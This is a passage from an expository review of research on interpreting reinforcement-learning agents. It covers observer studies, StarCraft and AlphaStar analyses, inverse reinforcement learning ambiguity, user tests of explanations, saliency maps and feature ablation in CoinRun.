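The shelter result is evidence against the idea that the agents had a general ability to build. They had made shelters for hundreds of millions of games, yet they learned this task no faster than agents that had never seen a box. The researchers also tested agents from each of the six phases. On the two building tasks, agents from the first phase, which had not yet used any tools, did about as well as later ones. On lock and return, which requires memory, agents from the last phase did 20% better than those from the first. Agents from the first phase were the best at object counting, and performance declined after that.

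Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the scene, but not their skills, which were too closely tied to the original game. The tests cannot confirm this because the team replaced the last layer of each network with new parameters before retraining, so the results measure how quickly the network learned a task, not what the agent could already do. Most of the comparisons also use only three training runs. The tests therefore give little support for predicting that the hiders can build in other tasks, although "the hiders build forts" remains a good description of their play in hide-and-seek.

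### What observers infer about a learning agent

Baker and colleagues had designed their game and knew the reward, but Hilpert and colleagues studied what other people infer when they watch an agent learn. In the first of two studies, they interviewed nine people, five with some background in reinforcement learning, who watched the frozen-lake agent and said aloud what they thought was happening. The interviews produced 264 statements, including 50 about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned.

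Many of the statements described the agent as if it were a thinking person. One participant said that the agent had realised it could not use the first two rows and was considering the third. The program only kept a table of estimated returns for each action on each square, and adjusted the table as the agent moved. Hilpert and colleagues suspect that people attributed deliberate strategy to what was largely trial and error. They also note that their method may have encouraged this, because the figure on the ice looked human and one question was about what was going on in the agent's "brain".

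Believing that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible" is a more understandable mistake. Falling into the water ends the game without a reward, so an agent that pursues only the exit also learns to avoid the water. To tell the two aims apart, an observer would need a lake where the safest route is much longer than a slightly riskier one.

The second study was larger, and its agents looked less human. Thirty-four people watched a cleaning robot learn to cross a room without breaking vases and a robot arm learn to push a box of medication across a table. The researchers split each robot's training into an early, a middle and a late clip. After each clip, participants estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and answered open questions about its goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning. The researchers extracted 1,105 statements from the 816 answers.

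Participants followed the robots' progress well. They thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later, and the robots' actual rewards showed the same reversal. People generally expect a learner to improve, which could explain rising estimates but not the reversal. The paper shows the agreement in a graph but does not calculate how close it was. Participants also had information that observers often lack, because the researchers told them the task and the rewards before showing them any clips.

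People who could judge how well a robot was doing still gave unreliable accounts of how it worked. Many people correctly mentioned trial and error or feedback, and some saw no evidence of any decisions. Others thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants or was calculating a path to the dirt. One said the arm's goal was to place the medication safely for the patient, although its reward depended on the position of the box and no patient appeared in the simulation.

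### What StarCraft commentators look for

An observer can watch all of the few squares on a frozen lake, but StarCraft II is much harder to follow. Two players gather resources, build bases and command armies, often in several places at once, and each sees only what is near their own units. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied how 16 professional commentators cope with this in ten tournament games. The players were human, but the researchers wanted to learn how software might explain an AI player.

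The commentators almost always kept a list on screen of what each player was currently building. When a fight was about to start, they often checked which units the players had, and when it ended they sometimes looked up the losses. They could see the whole map, but 36 times they switched to one player's view, usually to judge how much that player had learned by scouting. Observers of a trained agent also need to check what it can see, because a move that looks foolish to someone who can see everything may be sensible given what the agent can see.

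Dodge and colleagues sorted 1,024 of the commentators' explanations by the question or questions each one answered. Of these, 595 described what a player was doing or the state of the game, and 376 concerned what could happen. Only 27 explained why a player had done something, and 6 why a player had not. The researchers suggest that such explanations may be rare because a knowledgeable audience doesn't need to hear why a player made an expected move, and because it takes time to connect a move to something that happened earlier while the game continues.

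People who can pause the game behave much the same way. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, had 20 StarCraft players work in pairs to make sense of a replay that included an AI player. The pairs asked 202 questions, of which 148 were about what was happening and 21 about why something had or had not happened. About half of those 21 came up when the player did something unexpected or failed to do something expected. Even with a pause button, participants missed events that mattered to them. One noticed only late that a player had been constructing an important building. The pairs also disagreed about which moments in the game were decisive, with one marking 11 and another 65.

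Both players in the replay were in fact human professionals. The researchers had lied about the AI, and most participants believed them. One explained a habit of the supposed machine by saying that "he must have been programmed to spam". Hilpert's participants had done the reverse, seeing human deliberation in a simple program. In both studies, what people believed they were watching influenced how they explained it.

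### Letting software propose the strategies

A person can't study a thousand replays closely, but software can sort them and suggest what to look for. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) tried this on small StarCraft II battles. The agent has to destroy an enemy command centre, and can first capture other buildings to gain reinforcements. The most useful building is the Starport, which provides aircraft that the enemy in these battles cannot shoot down.

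The researchers recorded 1,000 games each from a trained agent, a program with hand-written rules, and a program that acted at random. They described every moment of every game with 51 features they chose themselves, such as whether the command centre had defenders or whether ground units were attacking it.

The software first turns each replay into a list of numbers that reflect how often and how early each condition held, and which actions tended to follow which. It then repeatedly merges the most similar replays into clusters, and uses the number of clusters that gives the most compact and best separated groups.

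Next, it searches for logical formulas that describe each cluster. In some formulas, a condition holds at some point and the agent mostly performs a particular action for a certain time afterwards. In others, the agent mostly performs an action until a goal is met. "Mostly" can mean 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, because a trained agent rarely follows a pattern without exception.

Many formulas will be true simply because of how the game works. To filter these out, the software compares the share p of the agent's replays that satisfy a formula with the share q of the random program's replays that do. It considers only formulas for which p is at least as large as q, and scores them by

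D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a formula holds in all of the agent's replays, so the second term is zero. If the formula also holds in half of the random replays, D is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it holds in only 5% of them, D is ln 20, or about 3.0, so the formula is much more specific to this agent.

Sequeira and colleagues knew the hand-written program's rules, so they could check the results against them. The software recovered several of the rules, including a plan to capture the Starport and attack with the aircraft while the ground units stayed in place. This is encouraging, but the researchers had partly based their features on that program, so the features were already suited to describing its rules.

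The trained agent was harder to interpret. It destroyed the command centre in only 13% of its games, compared with 52% for the hand-written program and 4% for the random one. The software divided 900 of the trained agent's replays into four clusters. In one, with 158 replays, the agent captured the Starport and then attacked with aircraft. In another, with 205, it usually lost all its units while trying to capture a building. A third contained only two replays, too few to interpret.

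The largest cluster, with 535 replays, showed the agent trying to capture a building and then wandering around the middle of the map. The researchers thought it seemed to be avoiding the enemy, but the search found no formula describing a purpose for the wandering, so they concluded that the agent was indecisive. That conclusion follows only if the 51 features and two types of formula could have expressed any purpose it had. The researchers also note that clustering compares whole games, while an agent may use several tactics within one game, so a cluster may not represent a single strategy.

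### Why many goals fit the same play

An agent's play could fit more than one goal even if the agent played perfectly and an observer knew what it would do in every situation. Better records and software would not remove this more basic difficulty. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) made the difficulty precise by characterising the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

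A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if no other action would ever have been better:

Q_R(s, π(s)) ≥ Q_R(s, a) for every state s and every action a

Here Q_R(s, a) is the return under R from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The behaviour therefore gives the observer a list of inequalities, and usually many reward functions satisfy them all. If R satisfies them, so does 5R, because multiplying every return by five leaves their order unchanged. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, since every policy is then equally good. Martin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list both cases, along with some forms of reward shaping that leave the best policy unchanged.

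An observer can dismiss a reward of zero as uninformative and does not need to distinguish a reward function R from 5R, because the two always lead to the same choices. Goals cause trouble when they lead to the same choices only in the situations the observer has seen. Suppose an agent starts on square 4 of a row of seven squares, with a coin on square 6 and a flag on square 7, where the game ends. One observer thinks the agent earns 1 for reaching the flag and nothing for the coin. Another thinks it earns 1 for each. With a discount factor of 0.9, both observers predict three moves to the right, although the return is 0.9², or 0.81, under the first hypothesis and 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71, under the second.

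If the coin is moved to square 3, just behind the agent, the agent's first move distinguishes the hypotheses. If only the flag counts, the best play is still three moves to the right. If the coin counts too, the agent should step back for it and then walk to the flag in four moves, because 1 + 0.9⁴ is about 1.66, twice what it would get by going straight to the flag. Moving the coin to square 5 would not have helped, because it would still have been on the way to the flag.

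Even this test cannot show that an agent places no value on the coin. If the coin is worth w to the agent, the detour is worthwhile only when w + 0.656 is greater than 0.81, so w must be above about 0.15. An agent that ignores the coin may still value it at 0.1. Trained agents rarely play perfectly, so one may also ignore a coin that it values much more.

Despite these problems, there is a good reason to describe agents by their goals. A reward function is often much shorter than the policy it leads to (McGill lecture slides, 2024). "It wants the coin" covers thousands of positions in four words, including many that nobody has seen. The description is therefore useful if it is right, but badly misleading if the agent has a different goal.

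### The dispute over AlphaStar's replays

In 2019, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank in StarCraft II. People who studied its games disagreed about how much strategy they showed. A few days after DeepMind's paper appeared, a former regular viewer of the game published a critical essay, also called *AlphaStar*. The essay argues that the agent had learned a few solid builds, or plans for what to construct and when, and carried them out with superb control of its units, but rarely adapted them to its opponent's play.

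The essay's most vivid evidence is a game in which AlphaStar surrounded its new units with its own factories, trapping them. It was playing Terran, a race whose factories can lift off the ground, but it destroyed one instead of moving it, then began to rebuild it before the units had left. It is hard to see a plan in this, but it is one incident, and the author chose it partly because it was funny.

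A broader claim is about another race, Zerg, which strong players play by scouting and adjusting. According to the essay, AlphaStar's Zerg agents relied on early attacks that were easy to stop if the opponent expected them. AlphaStar's agents trained against one another, so, on this account, those playing the other two races had never practised against a Zerg player who prepared for a long game, which made them weaker against human Zerg players. Win rates for each pair of races could test this, but the essay gives none.

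AlphaStar's results are the main evidence against the view that it only recited plans, since such an agent should have trouble with strong human opponents, who do not all play alike. The essay accepts that AlphaStar beat weak players easily and did well against good ones, and that it must have learned concepts such as attacking a unit or staying out of its range. But it adds that AlphaStar almost never beat the very best players. Many opponents also did not know they were facing AlphaStar until people identified its accounts, so they had little chance to prepare for its habits.

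An agent can reach Grandmaster rank and still be fairly criticized for poor strategy, because people may judge its play by more than results. Dodge and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 20 experienced players assessed StarCraft programs. The players' ranking differed from one based on win rates, partly because they gave more weight to good decisions.

Part of the dispute is over what "strategy" means. If a strategy is a short description that predicts play, an early attack that AlphaStar makes in game after game is an unusually clear one. The essay uses the word more strictly, requiring the player to reason about how its opponent could respond. It says that AlphaStar cannot do this, but that enough training could produce a policy identical to that of an agent that does. If so, no replay can show whether an agent reasons this way.

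Replaying a game many times from the same position could settle the narrower question of whether AlphaStar adapts. An experimenter would let AlphaStar's scout find an early attack in half of the games and a slow expansion in the other half, then compare what AlphaStar builds next. If it builds the same things in both cases, the critics are right about that situation. If its choices differ in ways that suit what the scout found, its play is more than a fixed plan, whatever is happening inside the network.

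## Whether explanations help people predict an agent

A replay of AlphaStar shows what the agent did, but not what its network predicted would follow from each option. Software can chart an agent's predictions, pick out a few revealing moments from thousands of games, or answer questions about why the agent acted as it did. Researchers call all of these explanations. To find out whether an explanation helps, they usually show it to some people, show others only the game, and ask everyone the same questions about the agent.

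### Three tests of understanding

The most direct test of whether people understand an agent's strategy is to stop the game and ask them what the agent will do next. But some moves are easy to predict without knowing anything about the agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked people for 14 predictions. On four, at least 75% of those who had seen no explanation were right, which left little room for an explanation to help.

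Researchers also ask people to choose between agents, for example which of two should play on their behalf. A developer might face a similar choice, but making it requires knowledge of the game as well as the agent. A third test is to have people describe an agent's goals, or pick from a list the objects most important to those goals. The researchers can score the answers because they chose the agent's reward.

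Many studies also ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation. People can like an explanation that misleads them and dislike one that helps, so a developer who asks users which explanation they prefer could easily pick the wrong one. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of agents that play Pacman. People who saw an older type of explanation scored higher on a test of understanding than people who saw none (1.18 against 0.80 out of 3), but they were less satisfied (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that explanations improved people's predictions in StarCraft II without significantly changing how well people felt they understood the agent.

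### Splitting a predicted reward into parts

Many agents estimate the return from each action, Q(s, a), and choose the action with the highest estimate. From these totals an observer can see which action the agent prefers and by how much, but not why. Reward decomposition keeps different kinds of reward apart. The designer sorts the rewards into types, and the agent learns a separate prediction Q_c for each type c. It then adds them up to choose an action:

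Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Software can draw each Q_c as a bar. Suppose an agent has to attack one of two enemy forts and predicts these rewards:

| Kind of predicted reward | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemies | 60 | 25 |
| Destroying enemies | 50 | 20 |
| Damage to friends | −70 | −10 |
| Total | 40 | 35 |

The agent attacks the large fort because its total is 40 points and the small fort's is 35. The totals are close, but the bars show that the large fort earns 65 more points from enemies and loses 60 more for damage to friends. If the penalties for damage to friends doubled on another map, the large fort would be worth −30 and the small one 25, so the agent should switch to the small fort.

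A second agent could predict 30, 20 and −10 for the large fort and have the same bars as the first agent for the small one. Its totals would also be 40 and 35. Doubling the penalties would lower those totals to 30 and 25, so it would still attack the large fort. An observer who saw only the totals could not have known that the two agents would act differently.

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars in a simple strategy game of their own, where the agent had to attack one of four parts of the map at each decision. They recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course and divided them among four conditions: no explanation, reward bars, saliency maps, or both. The saliency maps showed which features of the objects most affected the agent's predictions. At each decision, people predicted the agent's choice before seeing it or any explanation of it. At the end, they described how the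 agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

Only the people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Taken together, the people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than everyone who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

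The evidence for the bars is therefore stronger, but some of the gain may come from participants repeating what the display showed. The researchers had told participants that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score, and a quarter of the basic marks were for saying that the agent tried to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who said this, 36 had seen the bars.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a less obvious problem. The agent predicted heavy losses from harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its predictions while it was still exploring and sometimes attacked friends at random, and the predictions still allowed for such accidents after exploration had ended. The agent's play showed little sign of the problem, because once trained it seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option.

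Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both types of explanation did worst and the control group did best. On one of these, people in the control group could correctly reason that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. But fewer explanations were not always better. On another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, apparently because the agent's own health was decisive and the bars did not show how much it mattered.

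Huber, Demmler and colleagues cite a study by Septon and colleagues in which reward decomposition helped people reach 60% of the maximum score on a test of what agents were pursuing. They note a practical drawback. Developers have to design the agent and its reward function for this method and cannot simply apply it to an agent they have already trained.

### Choosing which moments to show

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed that software should show people the moments when the choice of action matters most. They measured importance by differences between the agent's predicted returns, for instance between the best and the worst action:

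I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

A situation's importance is the difference between the values the agent assigns to its best and worst options. If Pacman is in an empty corridor and its two options are worth 10 and 9, the importance is 1, but if a ghost is approaching from one side and they are worth 10 and −50, it is 60. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a study in which Amir and Amir showed people highlights, chosen by importance, of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. People judged which agents were better more accurately from these highlights than from other summaries. But because the method relies on the agent's own estimates of value, it may leave out a dangerous situation that the agent has not learned to recognise.

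Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested a version of highlights that also avoids showing similar moments. They trained one Pacman agent with the usual reward, one that earned reward only for eating power pills, and one that lost 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. They showed 133 people summaries made of five short clips each. The clips were either highlights or randomly chosen moments, with or without saliency maps.

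People who saw highlights were significantly better at picking out the objects that mattered to each agent, and they were more satisfied. Among people without saliency maps, those who saw highlights were also better at choosing the higher-scoring of two agents. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference, though there were signs that they helped people describe strategies when the clips were well chosen. Most participants did not mention using the maps. One was unsure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area.

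Highlights of decisive moments can still give a one-sided impression. Sequeira and Gervasio compared 11 types of summary for Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious, and a third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river and never got across it. The researchers analysed answers from 77 people, who thought they were watching human players and judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was.

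No type of summary gave people an accurate impression of all three agents. Clips of only the worst or the rarest moments could make the agents seem equally bad, and clips of only the best moments were also misleading. The researchers scored the difference between people's answers and the agents' records from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. When people judged where the overcautious agent needed practice, the difference was 0.75 after clips of rare situations and 0.04 after a mixture of rare and common ones. Showing one clip of every type left people less confident than any other summary did, and often mistaken.

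After every type of summary, people misjudged the agent that avoided the river, with a difference of at least 0.44 on the same question. This may be partly due to how Sequeira and Gervasio marked the answers. They assumed that an agent most needed practice where it died most often. This agent usually died when a car hit it, because it would not go into the river, so they marked down viewers who correctly said that it needed practice in the river.

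### Answering "why" and "why not"

Madumal and colleagues built software that answers questions about an agent's actions in a simplified version of StarCraft II. They drew a graph by hand of how nine quantities in the game affect one another and which of the agent's four actions change them. As the agent trained, the software estimated the strength of these effects from the agent's experience. To explain an action, the software follows the graph from that action to the reward and reports the first and last steps.

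Suppose the agent builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The agent has one depot, and according to the model, barracks would be the better choice if the agent had three. The software therefore answers that the agent needs more depots and that its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The researchers divided 120 people into four equal groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw simpler explanations that named relevant quantities, and two saw causal explanations with different levels of detail. Participants watched five clips, during which those given explanations could ask questions, and then made eight predictions. Participants scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

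People given the less detailed causal explanations scored an average of 10.90 out of 16, compared with 8.97 for those given simpler explanations and 8.53 for those given none. Both differences were significant (p = 0.034 and p = 0.006). People given more detailed causal explanations scored 10.20, which was not significantly better than no explanation. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned little that helped them predict the agent. The less detailed causal explanations raised scores by about 2.4 points over no explanation, or slightly more than one extra correct prediction in eight.

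It is less clear that the explanations taught people about this particular agent. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the equations describe the game, not the agent's policy. They can show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. Participants may therefore have predicted better because they had learned how StarCraft works. However, Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's experience with StarCraft and their scores, so knowing the game may not have helped much.

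The later paper's method follows the agent's choices more closely by training a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate them. It uses the tree together with the causal graph, and also predicts which later action the current one will make possible. The idea came from 240 explanations written by people, many of which mentioned such future actions. A distal explanation, which includes a future action, might be that the agent is training soldiers because it has fewer than the 18 it needs to attack.

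Ninety people then tried three tasks, each with a different type of explanation. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Task | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three tasks, but significantly better than causal ones only in the last. In that task, people said what they themselves would do next rather than what the agent would do, so the largest difference in the table is evidence about cooperation and only indirectly about prediction. An explanation that names the action the agent is preparing for may be especially useful to a partner who can help with it.

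### Altering the game until the agent acts differently

A counterfactual explanation shows an altered situation in which the agent would choose a different action. For example, when Pacman heads away from a pill despite a short, direct route to it, the agent may be avoiding a nearby ghost, or it may not have learned the route. If the agent would take that route with the ghost gone, it is more likely that it was avoiding the ghost.

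GANterfactual-RL produces counterfactual explanations as images. Huber, Demmler and colleagues sorted frames of the game by the action the agent chose in each, then trained an image generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame that could belong to another. They trained it to produce realistic images that match the intended action and to avoid changes that make the original frame hard to recover.

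Huber, Demmler and colleagues showed three groups of 30 people five important moments from each of three Pacman agents. One group saw no counterfactuals, one saw counterfactual images from an older method, and one saw images from GANterfactual-RL. People scored a point for each agent if they identified the object it focused on. The average was 0.80 out of 3 without counterfactuals and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL images (p = 0.001). However, people who saw the GANterfactual-RL images were no more satisfied and no better at choosing which agent would score more points or survive longer. The researchers suggest that people often assume an agent that survives longer will also score more, whereas an aggressive agent can score highly by eating ghosts while they are vulnerable.

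Two problems call for caution about the improvement from 0.80 to 1.65. First, the researchers excluded seven people from the group given the new images and none from the group without counterfactuals. One ground for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could apply only to people who were given them, so the remaining participants in the first group may have been more attentive. Second, the images were often wrong in separate tests, where only 46% to 59% of them made the Pacman agents choose the intended action. If the images in the study were no more accurate, many participants saw a false caption about what the agent would do.

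A realistic image may also show a situation that the agent would hardly ever reach. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) give the example of an agent that can open a door with either a red or a blue key. If the agent almost always takes the blue key, people learn little about how it plays from being told, correctly, that it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red one.

Their software therefore searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the current state x to one where the agent would take the action a′ that the observer asked about. It looks for the sequence with the lowest value of

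L(x, A, a′) = αR + βF + γS

R is the number of actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose these actions itself. S is 1 minus the share of simulations in which the agent takes action a′ at the end. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. If the agent would choose three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.36, so F is 0.64. If it then takes a′ in seven out of ten simulations, S is 0.3.

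Gajcin and Dusparic report that people understood and predicted agents better with RACCER's counterfactuals than with GANterfactual-RL's. However, they tested both methods in small grid games, and GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, so the results may understate how well it can perform.

### From designed differences to real faults

Most of these experiments show that some explanation improves some measure of understanding, but an improvement on one measure often fails to carry over to another. The results also probably overstate how much explanations help, because researchers need a correct answer to score people's answers against and often build it into the agent. For example, a Pacman agent that earns reward only from power pills has an obvious goal. OpenAI's developers had no such answer to look for when their Dota agent ignored Roshan. The agent's unnecessary fear of harming friends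 in Anderson and colleagues' game is closer to a real fault, since nobody planned it. Only about one in eight of the people who saw the reward bars noticed it.

Most participants were students or online workers with no special knowledge of AI, and the games were small or simplified. Developers might learn more from a chart of predicted rewards because they know how the agent learned to predict them, or less because they already have other ways to investigate the agent.

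A more recent experiment involved experienced players, but too few to change the overall conclusion. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, used MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources and produce units. Their software estimates from replays how the number of one type of unit affects later changes in the number of another, while allowing for the other numbers. It draws these effects as arrows, so nobody has to draw a causal graph by hand. In one position, for example, it indicated that producing more ranged units would reduce the number of enemy heavy units.

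Eight people, each with more than seven years' experience of such games, predicted what would happen a few steps later. With the causal graph, all eight answers were correct. Without it, four of the eight were correct, although people could then look at earlier states and at scores for how much each feature mattered. If each person answered once in each condition, as the totals suggest, four people were right only with the graph. If the graph made no difference, there would still be a one in 16 chance that all four differences favoured it. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. One expert was confused at first by two arrows showing that ranged and heavy units each reduced the other, and needed the experimenter's help to see that the agent had to choose which of the two to produce.

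## Checking an interpretation against the network's internals

The causal graph that helped those eight experienced players came from replays, so it could improve their predictions without describing anything the network computes. To find out whether a strategy inferred from play matches what happens inside the agent, researchers have to examine the network and then change it. In the key-and-door game, for example, one number inside the network might be high whenever the agent carries the key. The network may use that number to decide when to head for the door, or the number may only reflect the key's absence from the floor and have no effect on any action. Researchers can test this by setting the number high while the key is still on the floor. If the agent walks to the door without the key, the number influences its decisions. If it fetches the key as usual, the number probably doesn't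 matter, although the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

### Blurring the screen to see what matters

A saliency map shows which parts of the screen most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time. The score for the patch around pixel (i, j) at time t is

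S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here, I is the sequence of frames up to time t, and I′ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame. π_u is the set of scores the network gives the possible actions before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose the network scores three actions 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes the scores to 1, 1 and 1, that patch gets ½(1² + 0² + 1²), or 1. If blurring a corner of the background only lowers the first score to 1.9, that patch gets 0.005. The researchers did this for every fifth pixel across and down. They made a second map the same way from the critic's estimate of future reward.

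Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the maps highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent always behave in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report testing it with games against an opponent that moves differently.

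The researchers got firmer evidence from an experiment in which they knew which agents had been given a hint. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a few pixels to the top of the screen that gave away the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random values there. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but saliency maps clearly highlighted the extra pixels only for the agents that could use them. Of 31 students who watched videos of a pair of Breakout agents, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy. After they saw the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did.

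Maps can also help a developer find a fault in the training. The maps of several weak Ms. Pac-Man agents did not highlight the ghosts, which prompted the researchers to look at the reward. They noticed that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so it could learn that being caught was bad only from the loss of later rewards.

### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

Blurring changes the network's input, so a saliency map made this way shows that certain pixels affect the output, but not what the network uses them for. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps. Of these claims, 40 included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims on their own agents, using versions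 of Atari games in which they could alter the game itself.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind it. Saliency maps tend to highlight the tunnel, and people have inferred that agents aim at it. If agents aim at tunnels in general, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. Researchers tested this by shifting the bricks sideways, and found that the highlight grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. "The agent aims at tunnels" is therefore too general a reading of the map. However, the researchers compared saliency maps and not the paths of the ball, so the experiment does not show where the agent would have aimed.

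Amidar is a maze game in which the agent has to cover every passage and avoid enemies. Saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the agent's character. Researchers froze the display, reset it to zero every few steps, filled it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, while the highlight on the score stayed much the same. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The maps correctly showed that the display mattered, but they did not indicate which changes would reduce the reward most.

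The researchers also had the impression that the maps highlighted enemies more when they were close to the agent. A negative correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency would fit that impression. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.298 to 0.119. When the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero. They recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, not to confirm them. The Pong map is therefore a good reason to test whether the winning shot still works when the opponent behaves differently.

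### Finding and removing features in CoinRun

Another study began its analysis in the middle of an agent's network rather than with the images on the screen. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin lies at the right-hand end of each level. The game generates every level at random from platforms, walls, boxes, lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies. The agent had no memory, so each image it received also showed its current speed in one corner. Only the coin brought a reward, so the critic's estimate was roughly the probability of finishing the level.

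The researchers measured how much each part of one layer's activity raised or lowered that estimate. They scaled the activity A up from zero to its actual level and added up each part's effect along the way:

contribution = A × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

F is the rest of the network, which turns the layer's activity into the estimate, ∇F is how sensitive the estimate is to each part of that activity, and α goes from 0 to 1. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate for zero activity. If these two estimates are 0.9 and 0.6, for instance, the difference is 0.3, and a coin might contribute 0.4 and a buzzsaw −0.1.

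The researchers then grouped contributions that tended to occur together and looked up the images in which each group was most active. Several groups, or features, corresponded to recognisable things. One responded to coins, one to buzzsaws and one to enemies moving left. Another responded both to enemies moving right and to the agent itself.

These features helped explain why the agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. Because the network had no memory, the agent drifted towards the hidden buzzsaw, and by the time it came back into view a collision was unavoidable. An observer who saw only the collision might have wrongly concluded that the agent had not learned to avoid buzzsaws and given it more practice with them.

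The network also detected objects that were not there. The researchers found these cases by searching for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the critic had estimated. Once, the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall, and the critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. Another time, the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's own crouching figure, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did, so a replay would not have revealed it.

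To test their labels, the researchers edited the network so that it could no longer use a chosen feature. If v is the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to buzzsaws, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes whatever part of the activity lies along v and keeps the rest. If v is (0, 1, 0), an activity of (3, 5, 2) becomes (3, 0, 2). The researchers ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

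| Version of the agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed about 34 times as often because of buzzsaws, while its other failures hardly changed. This specific effect is strong evidence that the feature's label was right. Removing the feature for enemies moving left also led to more collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

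The label was still incomplete. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited agent did when the buzzsaws were visible. The network must therefore have had another way to detect buzzsaws that the analysis had missed.

A feature's contribution to the critic's estimate can also be misleading about what an agent pursues. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, so the network could add 1% to its estimate for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with the same total in every training level. A coin feature therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will go after a coin somewhere else. The CoinRun agents that ran past displaced coins are an example.

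### Why varied levels may make a network easier to read

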